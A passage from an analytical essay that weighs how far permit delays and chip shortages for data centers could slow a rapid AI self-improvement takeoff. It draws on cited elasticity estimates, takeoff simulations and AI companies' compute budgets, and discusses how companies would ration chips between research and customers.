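They then counted experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and the estimate fell to −0.10. This measure may be better if small trials mislead, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labor cannot replace near-frontier experiments at all.

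The two estimates differ because one measures raw compute and the other measures near-frontier experiments. A given amount of computation became cheaper every year, but flagship training runs grew faster than its price fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout. If the relevant input is raw compute, which got cheaper, this is what one would expect if compute and researchers were substitutes. If it is near-frontier experiments, which got more expensive, the growing share points to complements.

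The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments for every company in every year, leaving almost no way to detect companies adjusting that number when prices change. It would produce an estimate of roughly zero even if labor could replace experiments quite well. The estimate for raw compute uses the same assumed series, which might have grown because of ambition and investors' money as much as prices.

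Chan and colleagues accept that an explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say nobody yet knows whether they do. To find out, the companies would need to learn how far researchers can predict a large model's behavior from small ones.

### The case that the bottleneck is weaker

Tom Davidson argues in a note for Forethought that the estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They mostly come from changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, while an explosion would change the ratio by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms learn to reorganize production around whatever they have plenty of. AI researchers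 that think quickly might do that in weeks.

Davidson mainly argues that the implied ceilings are too low to believe. He imagines a company that suddenly has trillions of superintelligent researchers, who could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, work at smaller scale and tune every part of the system. He finds it implausible that all this would speed up AI software progress by less than ten times. He prefers an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 30 times or more.

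An elasticity of 0.83 gives much the same path as an elasticity of 1 until there is about 100,000 times as much AI labor as human labor. If Davidson is right, the compute bottleneck would come late in a takeoff, when most of the danger might already have passed or materialized.

He also answers the worry about near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it shows less about a world with fixed chips. Training runs were growing throughout that period, and evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that much of the gain from better methods depended on that growth.

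Davidson thinks there is a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These estimates are opinions informed by models, and Davidson says further research could change his mind.

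### How close AI is to the threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much each improvement in AI currently speeds up AI research, which avoids having to guess the elasticity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, and calculate that the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, replacing the older model with the newer one would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

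They estimate that the return in recent years has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey overstates the gain, and labor is only part of research, so the true figure is probably lower. But they also think the return per point is rising. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

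Two of the inputs behind the 15% are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better methods are worth as much as the equivalent increase in training compute. If many methods help only in larger training runs, fixed chips would weaken the loop and raise the threshold. The paper also assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, but the growth of research effort is now hard to estimate. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

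A loop that crosses the threshold may later fall back below it. If AI speeds up only some parts of training, the remaining parts come to take up most of the computation. For example, if AI can optimize half of a training run's computation, even perfect optimization of that half would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They also think sustained acceleration is more likely to begin in easily checked work, such as coding and mathematics, than across all human expertise, so some fields might take off well before others.

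Cunningham and colleagues list cancelled American data centers among the political barriers that could stop an acceleration, and say the cancellations matter if compute scaling remains important. That condition is essential because they define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in compute. Cancelling new data centers could therefore prevent such an acceleration from starting, but would not by itself stop one already under way.

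### Does better research judgment save compute?

The production function treats experiment compute as a fixed quantity, but a researcher who chooses experiments well learns more from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI systems can do this better than people. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing which documents to train a small model on. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The system under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI agent, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. For comparison, 24 experts with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the tasks with the same agent and budget. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best human attempt at each task.

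They then compared how much chip time each needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models they tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, was about 0.03 times as efficient. The ratio has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert's.

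Making experiment compute more productive directly loosens the bottleneck. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a 2.3-fold gain in productivity raises the ceiling from 2 to 4.6. If efficiency keeps improving as AI improves, no fixed ceiling applies, because better software raises both inputs. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index now raises effective experiment compute by about 15%. Together with the gains that Cunningham and colleagues counted, this would be enough for a self-sustaining loop across most of the plausible range, if AI directs every experiment.

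If a company still spends a third of its research budget on human researchers, software progress on existing chips would sustain itself only under the more favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Experiments probably take more than that at companies where they use most of the research compute. Jaffe and Sherburn call all of these calculations naive extrapolations.

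The test also overstates AI's ability in ways that matter for the argument about compute. Its experiments fit on one H100, so they are far smaller than the near-frontier ones that labor may be unable to replace. Each task came with a fast, accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the measured efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although the human experts it was compared with still had their scores. Models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they use, have doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

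None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component. Most tuned known recipes or combined published ones. The human experts invented nothing either, so the tasks may not reward invention. Still, progress that depends on new ideas could be slower than the trend suggests.

Research also involves judging which problems deserve attention, which TasteVal does not measure. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, whose labels human researchers agree with about 77% of the time. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE* that models did worse on it than human researchers. The comparison is not entirely even, because the people had discussed and adjusted their judgments and the models had no chance to.

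### Gains without a new model

A company can also get better results from a model it has already trained by improving the software around it, without a new training run. This software, often called *scaffolding*, gives the model tools, files and instructions, lets it run code and controls when it checks its work.

In a small example from their study, Jaffe and Sherburn changed the program around Opus 5.0 so that the model had to produce at least 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before it could sit idle during an experiment. The model began to predict results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4, at 53% higher cost. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no true gain. If the gain is real, a company short of experiment compute could save some by using more inference compute.

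Extra compute can also make a model more capable when its answers can be checked. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each try, and a program can reliably identify correct answers. Two independent tries would solve 75% of the problems, and three would solve 87.5%. Many coding and mathematical tasks allow this kind of check, but tasks without one gain much less. Repeated tries on the same problem are also rarely independent, so the gains are usually smaller than in this example.

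Slow permitting hardly affects work on scaffolding, because scaffolding consists mostly of short programs and written instructions. A shortage of chips would slow this work somewhat, since developers have to run the model many times to find out which changes help. The gains may also level off for any one model, and some arrangements, such as large teams of cooperating agents, may need a more capable model to work well.

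Large training runs are another obstacle because they can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between model generations even if AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues mention that a company could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, though nobody knows by how much.

### What a shortage of chips would do

AIs doing research need chips, and so do their experiments, so a shortage would reduce both. More compute would therefore speed up even a software explosion. Under Chan and colleagues' numbers, a company with a tenth fewer chips throughout would need about 20 months instead of 17 to make progress ten times faster. That three-month delay probably overstates the effect of friction. Refusals at the 2026 pace might remove a tenth of new American capacity in 2027 and 2028, which is a smaller share of total capacity, and the company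 could make up the difference by moving chips from serving customers to research. Friction could also delay the arrival of AI good enough to start the loop of AI improving AI, which would then run on whatever chips were installed.

If labor is a poor substitute for experiments, permit delays matter much more. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and as much research labor as compute, losing a tenth of the experiment compute lowers research effort by about 5%. With unlimited AI labor, it lowers effort by the full 10%, because compute is then the only scarce input. In the long run, software can improve only as fast as compute growth allows, so recurring permit delays would slow a takeoff much as they slow the growth of the time horizon in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

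Davidson's range lies between these cases. The loop would be unconstrained at first and approach its limit later, so having fewer chips would delay a takeoff only a little early on and perhaps a lot near the end.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models a separate limit, which is that research may produce software for a more capable system before anyone has the hardware to run it. In his model, compute can speed up research without changing whether the self-improvement loop amplifies itself, but a company can use a new capability only when it has enough physical capacity. He assumes that a system far beyond human experts needs 100 times the compute of one that matches them, and that capacity grows about 28% a year.

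He then varies the *headroom*, the ratio of available compute to the compute needed for human-level AI, measured when the software first reaches that level. If available compute is eight times what is needed, software progress determines the takeoff's speed and construction makes no difference. If it is twice what is needed, hardware becomes the limit partway through, and on his numbers the takeoff lengthens from about 12 years to nearly 16. If it is only three-quarters of what is needed, the shortage also delays human-level AI.

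Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, and real capacity has been growing far faster, about 3.3-fold a year by an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under four years. But if software went from human level to far beyond it in half a year, as in Burtsev's fastest scenario, capacity would less than double in that time. Most of the hundredfold increase would have to exist beforehand, or a shortage of hardware would slow the takeoff. The buildings that mattered most would then be those finished before the takeoff began. A permit refused in 2026 could therefore slow the takeoff, but permit decisions made during it would come too late to affect it.

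## How much time could friction buy, and when?

Friction could delay a takeoff by at most as long as a complete stop in new compute would. No county or governor can order such a stop, but forecasters can model one and see how far their predicted dates move.

### Stopping compute in a model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. One is the *automated coder*, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Another is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between these two milestones is a reasonable stand-in for the length of takeoff, though a little longer, because an automated coder may still trail human experts at other work.

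The model tracks one leading company's *effective compute*, which is its actual compute multiplied by its software efficiency. The company splits its chips in fixed shares among training, experiments and running AI coders. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding, which speeds up research and improves the software further. A halt to compute growth therefore slows progress through all three uses of the chips.

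In spring 2026, during an online argument about Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium, one of the modelers simulated a halt to all growth in training and experiment compute from a chosen date, using the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Compute stops growing | Automated coder | From coder to superintelligence | Superintelligence |
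|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years | 2031 |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years | About 2035 |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years | Mid-2040s or later |

The automated coder arrives about eight years later if the stop comes in 2027 rather than 2029. The 2027 stop adds about nine years before the automated coder and roughly four or more after it. The 2029 stop adds only one year before the coder, but it still makes the next stage three times as long. Starting early has a similar effect under the proposals for deliberately slowing AI in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where it lengthens the time to the automated coder more than it lengthens takeoff.

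### Why the date matters so much

A stop cuts off new chips but leaves installed ones running. If the company's compute would otherwise have tripled every year, then after one month it has about 91% of the compute it planned, after one year a third, and after two years a ninth.

A company whose chip stock stops growing in 2029 has two advantages over one whose stock stops growing in 2027. Two more years of growth give it between four and nine times as many chips, since the modelers expect growth to slow from about threefold a year to about twofold by 2030. It is also only about 1.2 years from the automated coder when growth stops, so it gets there before its chip shortage becomes very large. The company that stops in 2027 is still more than three years away at full speed, and has to make most of that progress while falling further behind its plan.

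The modeler explained the size of the slowdown with a simplified version of the research equation. From interviews and surveys, the group estimates that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5 times. A hundred times as much coding labor only doubles it, which the modeler rounded up to a tripling to allow for extra researchers as well as coders. With K for experiment compute and L for labor, that gives approximately

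R ∝ K^0.4 × L^0.24

Experiment compute now triples each year and human labor doubles. The modeler expects that by 2030 compute will only double each year and labor will grow by 50%. At these growth rates, compute alone multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year, and labor alone by 1.1 to 1.2. Compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and the other 30% would continue if compute stopped growing.

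Software progress falls to 30% of its old pace gradually. Research effort doesn't drop when the stop begins, but it no longer rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The modeler roughly estimated that software would progress at about half its normal speed, averaged over the first twelve years. Training runs also stop growing. If larger runs supply half of all progress and better software the other half, then software at half speed leaves a quarter of the original pace, which matches the jump from three years to twelve in the 2027 run.

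AI coders soften the stop by making labor more plentiful, but the more coding a company automates, the more it has to wait for experiments. The modeler thought these effects might roughly cancel out. In this model, extra coding labor alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold. The four-year takeoff depends heavily on that ceiling, and Davidson and Houlden, who also hold compute constant, expect a much faster takeoff.

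The run also used an older version of the model. A later update by the AI Futures Project simulates the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely even without a compute stop. Both versions leave out AI that designs better chips or speeds up their manufacture. The modeler therefore thought the threefold slowdown was a slight underestimate, because this help would speed up a normal takeoff and a compute stop would remove it.

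In one respect, though, the modeled stop is harsher than any ban on new buildings, because a company that cannot open a new data center can still replace the chips in its old ones. Epoch AI's figures for record-setting sites imply that computation per watt has been rising by about 40% a year. Replacing chips early is expensive, and companies wouldn't do it at every site at once, but compute would still grow somewhat during a construction freeze.

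### Other estimates

Others in the same argument guessed different numbers. One thought that about half of algorithmic progress, or slightly more, depends on growing hardware, and that without that growth AI would advance at about a quarter of its present speed. The modeler's run gave almost exactly the same result, but the two estimates share much of their reasoning, so neither independently confirms the other.

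Another participant believed that the chips already installed were enough for AI that far exceeds people, though with some odd gaps in its abilities. On that view, even ending chip production worldwide would make the wait only 1.3 to 3 times longer, which would add about one to six years to a three-year wait. The disagreement is partly about what current systems lack. People who think that only larger models have ever helped with the missing abilities expect an end to chip production to slow progress a lot. Those who think better methods will eventually let a single machine do what now takes a data center expect a delay of a few years at most.

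A critic of the moratorium guessed that a full year's freeze on construction might delay frontier capabilities by only a few months. The critic was discussing a freeze that ends, unlike the stop that delays the automated coder by nine years in one model. If compute stands still for a year and then resumes its old rate of growth, it stays one year behind for good. By the modeler's rough numbers, larger training runs supply half of progress, which puts capability about six months behind. Experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the other half, and losing a year of its growth eventually adds another four months or so. The resulting delay of six to ten months is roughly consistent with the critic's guess.

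The delay would be shorter if companies caught up afterward. The critic expected them to spend the freeze building energy infrastructure for use when construction resumed. If they did, compute would grow faster than usual once the freeze ended.

These figures don't account for competitors. The model follows the leading company, and if only American companies slow down, a foreign competitor eventually takes the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months in raw capability. Because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models and methods, it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. It concludes that a slowdown in the United States alone can gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. An accidental slowdown caused by permitting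 delays at American sites alone would have the same limit.

### From a full stop to a partial delay

In practice, friction slows only some construction, and only some of the time. Schrager calls the control over technology that state moratoriums seem to offer "largely an illusion." How much time a partial delay buys depends mainly on whether the delay stays the same size or keeps growing. Two invented examples show the difference.

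In the first case, a company plans to triple its compute every year, but legal trouble delays a third of each year's additions by a year. The company starts with 9 units and plans to have 27 by the end of the year. That requires 18 new units, but 6 are late, so it ends the year with 21. In the second year it plans to reach 81, which requires 54 new units. Of those, 18 are late, but the 6 from the first year arrive, so it ends with 63. It ends both years with 7/9 of the compute it planned.

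Its compute still triples each year. At that rate, growing from 7/9 of the planned compute to all of it takes about 2.7 months, so the company reaches every level of compute 2.7 months late. The delay is still 2.7 months after ten years if the share of late buildings stays at a third. That share is plausible, since more than a third of the American capacity promised for 2027 had not begun land clearing by August 2026, but problems with power and money caused an unknown part of those delays. Friction alone would have to be very severe to cause a delay of this size.

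In the second example, friction slows the growth of compute from 3x a year to 2.5x. If capability grows in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, three years of progress takes about 3.6 years. The company is about two months behind after one year, and the delay keeps growing. It passes the first example's 2.7 months after about 16 months, and the company is a year behind after six years.

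Friction that only postpones buildings has to keep getting worse to hold down the growth rate of compute. For compute to grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, a quarter of the additions planned for the first year would have to arrive a year late, then almost half of those planned for the second year and nearly two-thirds of those planned for the third. By the sixth year, all of that year's planned additions would have to arrive a year late, and after that the delays would have to grow longer than a year. Delays could keep growing if approvals got slower every year as more counties adopted restrictions, or if the grid fell further behind demand. A county that always takes 18 months to decide would not hold down the growth rate.

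A fixed permitting delay pushes progress back once, while delays that keep lengthening slow progress for as long as they lengthen. For anyone hoping to buy time through permits, whether the average permit takes longer than it did the year before therefore matters more than how many months it takes.

When companies cancel buildings and never replace them, the lost capacity may or may not compound, depending on how companies plan. Suppose refusals prevent a tenth of new American capacity in 2027 and 2028, about as much as cancellations at the 2026 pace might remove. Consider an American company that has 10 units of compute at the start of 2027 and plans to have 90 at the end of 2028. If it sticks to its original plan and loses a tenth of the 80 new units, it ends with 82 and is about one month late. If investors instead fund each expansion as a multiple of what the company already has, its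 compute grows 2.8-fold each year rather than threefold. It ends with 78.4 units and is about six weeks late.

Outright refusals might delay compute by roughly a month to six weeks. This estimate leaves out delays to projects that still go ahead, and it assumes that none of the refused developers finds another site, which surely exaggerates the loss. Capability would probably be delayed somewhat less than compute, since part of software progress does not depend on having more chips.

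Friction could have a much larger effect than this arithmetic suggests if it held up one company's most important site. Oracle's Project Jupiter may be delayed by two years. But a frontier company that loses one campus usually has others, and it can shift its chips toward research or rent spare space from a competitor.

### When a refusal takes effect

Refusing a permit in mid-2026 hardly changes how much compute exists that year, because construction takes a year and a half or more. The refusal mostly removes capacity due in 2028 or later.

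Chips take less time to get. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 processors to one of its research clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and a company can order chips while the building goes up. After the chips arrive, the company still has to use them for a training run, or for experiments that feed into a later one. The first models that are worse because of a refusal in July 2026 would therefore probably come out at the end of 2028 or in 2029.

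The lag also gives the developer time to respond. If a company is refused a permit for a campus it expected to open in 2028 and finds another site within six months, it opens about six months late, not two years. An early refusal therefore delays the company less than a late one.

Obstacles that arise late in a project affect compute sooner. Project Jupiter was due to have power in 2027 when its pipeline ran into trouble, so the delay will affect its chips within about a year. The Texas freeze on grid approvals could have a similar effect on sites nearly ready to connect, though many projects in the Texas queue are years from opening or will never be built. Friction that started in 2026 might therefore reduce compute slightly in 2027 and more in later years.

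Rapid progress in 2026 is weak evidence about whether permits can slow AI. Time horizons doubled every 3.6 months by one estimate while counties and states were adopting restrictions. But AI companies trained and tested the models behind that progress in buildings that had their permits before the backlash became strong, so the same progress would have occurred however much permits matter. For the same reason, a slowdown in 2026 would not be good evidence that permits can slow AI.

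Even in 2028, it will be hard to test fairly whether friction has slowed AI. Whitfill and colleagues expected OpenAI's compute growth to slow at about that time anyway, and money and electricity were already short in late 2026. If capability then grows more slowly, any of these factors could explain it. Comparing similar sites would give better evidence. For instance, a study could compare well-financed campuses with signed power contracts that did and did not meet legal trouble, and check whether the companies that met it ended up with fewer running chips.

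### If the automated coder comes sooner

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the summer, the group reported individual medians ranging from 2027 to 2030. These dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from governments, so they are a suitable baseline for measuring the effect of friction.

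One of the group's methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. Two other methods, based on time horizons and AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates.

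If the automated coder arrives in mid-2028, the 2027 row of the table above no longer describes the effect of a stop in 2027. The stop would begin about a year and a half before the coder would otherwise arrive, much like the 2029 stop in the original run, which began 1.2 years before. It would probably delay the coder by a year or two and add more time during takeoff, rather than cause a nine-year delay followed by a long takeoff. The 2039 date for halting construction now therefore relies on a forecast that its source has since revised.

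An early date also narrows the period in which permit decisions matter. With Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median and the 1.33-year gap from the spring run, superintelligence would follow in the autumn of 2029. If buildings take about two years to go from permit to opening, those that open between these dates would need their permits between mid-2026 and the autumn of 2027. Later refusals would mostly affect buildings that open after the takeoff. On this schedule, New York and Texas acted just as the period began. But the timing is very uncertain. One of the group's forecasters gives a 60% chance that the automated coder will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

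If AI develops slowly, permitting friction has many years to build up, and repeated delays could considerably slow progress toward an automated coder. If AI develops fast enough for one to arrive in 2027, friction would cause less delay, because most of the relevant buildings already have their permits.

A rule aimed at AI research itself can slow progress late in a takeoff, which is when the AI Futures Project most wants it slowed. One proposal for deliberate pacing would let companies automate their research only with models at least nine months old. The group expects this rule to slow progress most at high capability levels, and to have a larger effect the faster the takeoff would otherwise be. Holding research compute to a constant percentage would instead gain most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels. A permit delay that lowers compute by a steady fraction is a weaker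 and less predictable version of this limit on compute, so most of the time it gains would probably come early.

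## Does friction slow the use of AI more than its development?

When a campus opens late and leaves a company short of chips, the company can choose whether to cut back on serving customers, training its next model or running experiments. Masley expects it to cut back on serving customers. The estimates so far mostly assume that it cuts everything in proportion.

### What a scarce chip can earn

Chips that serve customers earn money immediately, while chips that run experiments earn it only later, if at all, through a better model. Based on press reports about Anthropic's accounts, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025 and took in $4.5 billion, or about $1.67 for each dollar spent on inference.

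Companies also have to commit to much of their compute before they know how many customers they will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, since the company would go bankrupt if demand fell short. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), he would rather lose some customers for a while. A company that plans this cautiously will run short of compute when demand is high, even if every data center opens on time.

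The split between research and customers varies considerably by company. The table combines several of Epoch AI's estimates, and the OpenAI rows are approximate because they mix figures from different reports.

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8 billion | $8 billion | 50% |
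| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax (China), January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai (China), first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI found that OpenAI, like the two Chinese companies, spent most of its research and training money on work other than the final training runs of released models in 2024. If those runs took a tenth of that money, experiments and similar work took about two-thirds of everything OpenAI spent on compute that year.

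By 2025 customers were using a much larger share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that the company's total compute bill rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the 2025 compute as divided roughly evenly between research and inference. Research spending therefore grew by about 60%, while inference spending more than quadrupled and accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. A company growing this fast rarely has to take chips from one use to supply another, because it can choose where the new ones go.

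### How companies handled shortage in 2026

By June 2026 demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic had already capped usage at peak hours that spring because its servers could not keep up, and OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic also scheduled training around the peak, which means that customers took priority over research at the busiest times of day.

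A later change is harder to interpret. In August Anthropic announced that from September 14 it would permanently raise the weekly limits of Claude Code, its programming tool, by 25% (quoted in Reece 2026). A temporary increase of 50% was in force until then, so the change would cut users' limits by about 17%. The notice did not mention a shortage of chips, and the new limits were still higher than the old standard ones.

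Prices did not rise. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts with new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. The company absorbed the cost of the shortage by renting $5.0 billion of compute on short contracts at well above its long-term rates. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that this compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations were the main reasons an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. That quarter, the shortage hurt Anthropic's shareholders more visibly than its users or researchers.

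Permits had little to do with this, since demand had outrun what Anthropic had ordered. But an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects data centers delayed by local opposition, the grid or construction to have the same effect, forcing Anthropic to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. The analyst did not list cutting research among the options.

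### Why research might be spared

Suppose a company expected to have 100 units of compute and gets 90. If it doesn't cut research compute, customers lose all 10 units. With compute split evenly between research and customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, that is 20% of the customers' 50 units. Customers would lose 25% with Anthropic's split and 38% with OpenAI's 2024 split. A company that already devotes more of its compute to customers can therefore protect its research with a smaller percentage cut to theirs.

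A developer can't move every chip to research. Anthropic's models also run on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which accounted for roughly a tenth of its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI points out that a developer may not control such capacity well enough to use it for research. However, chips used for experiments sit idle more often than chips in a final training run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so a research team under pressure could probably get more out of the same hardware.

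Competition pushes companies to protect their research, especially if they think AI will soon do much of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing as a plan that depends on AI improving AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the amended filing, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," according to Rijo. A company that believes this will be more reluctant to move chips from research to serving customers.

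Leading AI companies can also get computing capacity that others now use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. If friction made compute scarcer, these companies could pay more to outbid smaller developers and ordinary businesses, and the shortage would fall on users who have never dealt with a frontier company.

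Inference is also easier to place than training. A large training run needs many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, which favors one huge campus, but a customer's request can run on a few chips almost anywhere. SambaNova, a chip company, is selling inference racks to telecom sites and colocation buildings, where many firms rent space. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, reports that the newest racks of graphics processors can need reinforced floors and 120 to 250 kilowatts each, while SambaNova's are light and air-cooled. SambaNova's vice president Anton McGonnell attributes the demand to slow construction, access to capital and, increasingly, "legislative hurdles." He has a commercial interest in promoting the racks, and the interview doesn't include an estimate of how much capacity such buildings could add. Still, an existing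 building usually already has zoning and a power connection, so a county moratorium on new data centers may not affect it.

Moving inference out of the big campuses frees them for training, which people sometimes cite as a reason friction slows development less. It also reduces the delay for users, as does better software for serving models. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of the difference probably comes from newer chips that suit the work better, and that part would shrink if fewer new chips went into service.

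### Revenue from users buys the next data center

A company that starves its customers to feed its research eventually has less money for research. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which better AI earns more, the earnings buy compute and data, and those make AI better again. The part of the loop that runs through training has the strength

ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. ε(Y,C) measures how much a company's income or budget, Y, responds to capability, C. The terms in brackets measure how much capability responds to training compute, T, and to data, D. A company with no spare chips for customers has a low ε(Y,C), because it can't serve more usage and can earn more from a better model only by raising its price. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that, as long as capability depends on growing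 compute, even minor obstacles to deploying models will slow revenue and therefore further scaling.

How much this matters depends on who pays for the compute. Cunningham and colleagues observe that outside investors, not customers, have financed most of the spending at AI companies. Anthropic's 2025 accounts fit that. If the company had lost a tenth of its compute and taken it all from what it used to serve customers, it would have lost a quarter of its revenue, about $1.1 billion. But it would also have saved about $0.7 billion in chip rental, leaving a net loss of around 5% of its $9.7 billion total spending, which investors could easily have covered.

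In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion covered 97% of its operating expenses, up from 46% in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that its compute spending was nearly $10 billion that quarter, more than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion more, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is over 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit that Nolan reports would cover about a sixth of that. Turning away a customer in 2026 therefore reduces Anthropic's future compute more than it did in 2025, particularly if investors judge the company by its sales and credit stays as tight as it became that autumn.

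But the loop is slow, because money earned this year pays for buildings that open in two or three years. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the one in which AI improves its own software. The software loop needs only abilities that are useful for research. An AI system could become much better at optimizing algorithms while becoming hardly more useful to a law firm or a hospital, and the company would need customers only to cover its costs.

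Training models also increasingly relies on inference, the same kind of computing used to serve users. In reinforcement learning on agent tasks, the system attempts each task many times, and every attempt is inference. The AI coders that work inside the companies also run on inference, and their share of OpenAI's research compute grew fast in 2026. This makes it easier for a company to move chips from customers to research, and some research could run in the old telecom buildings that handle customer traffic. But companies learn how agents fail at real work partly from their users, so a company that rations access collects less of that data.

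A shortage that lasts a year or so probably hurts users more than research, though the difference is smaller than Masley's argument suggests because companies tend to buy extra capacity when they run short. Over several years, the lost revenue slows research too, unless AI is by then doing enough of the research to make progress on the chips already installed.

### Would a slowdown favor useful applications?

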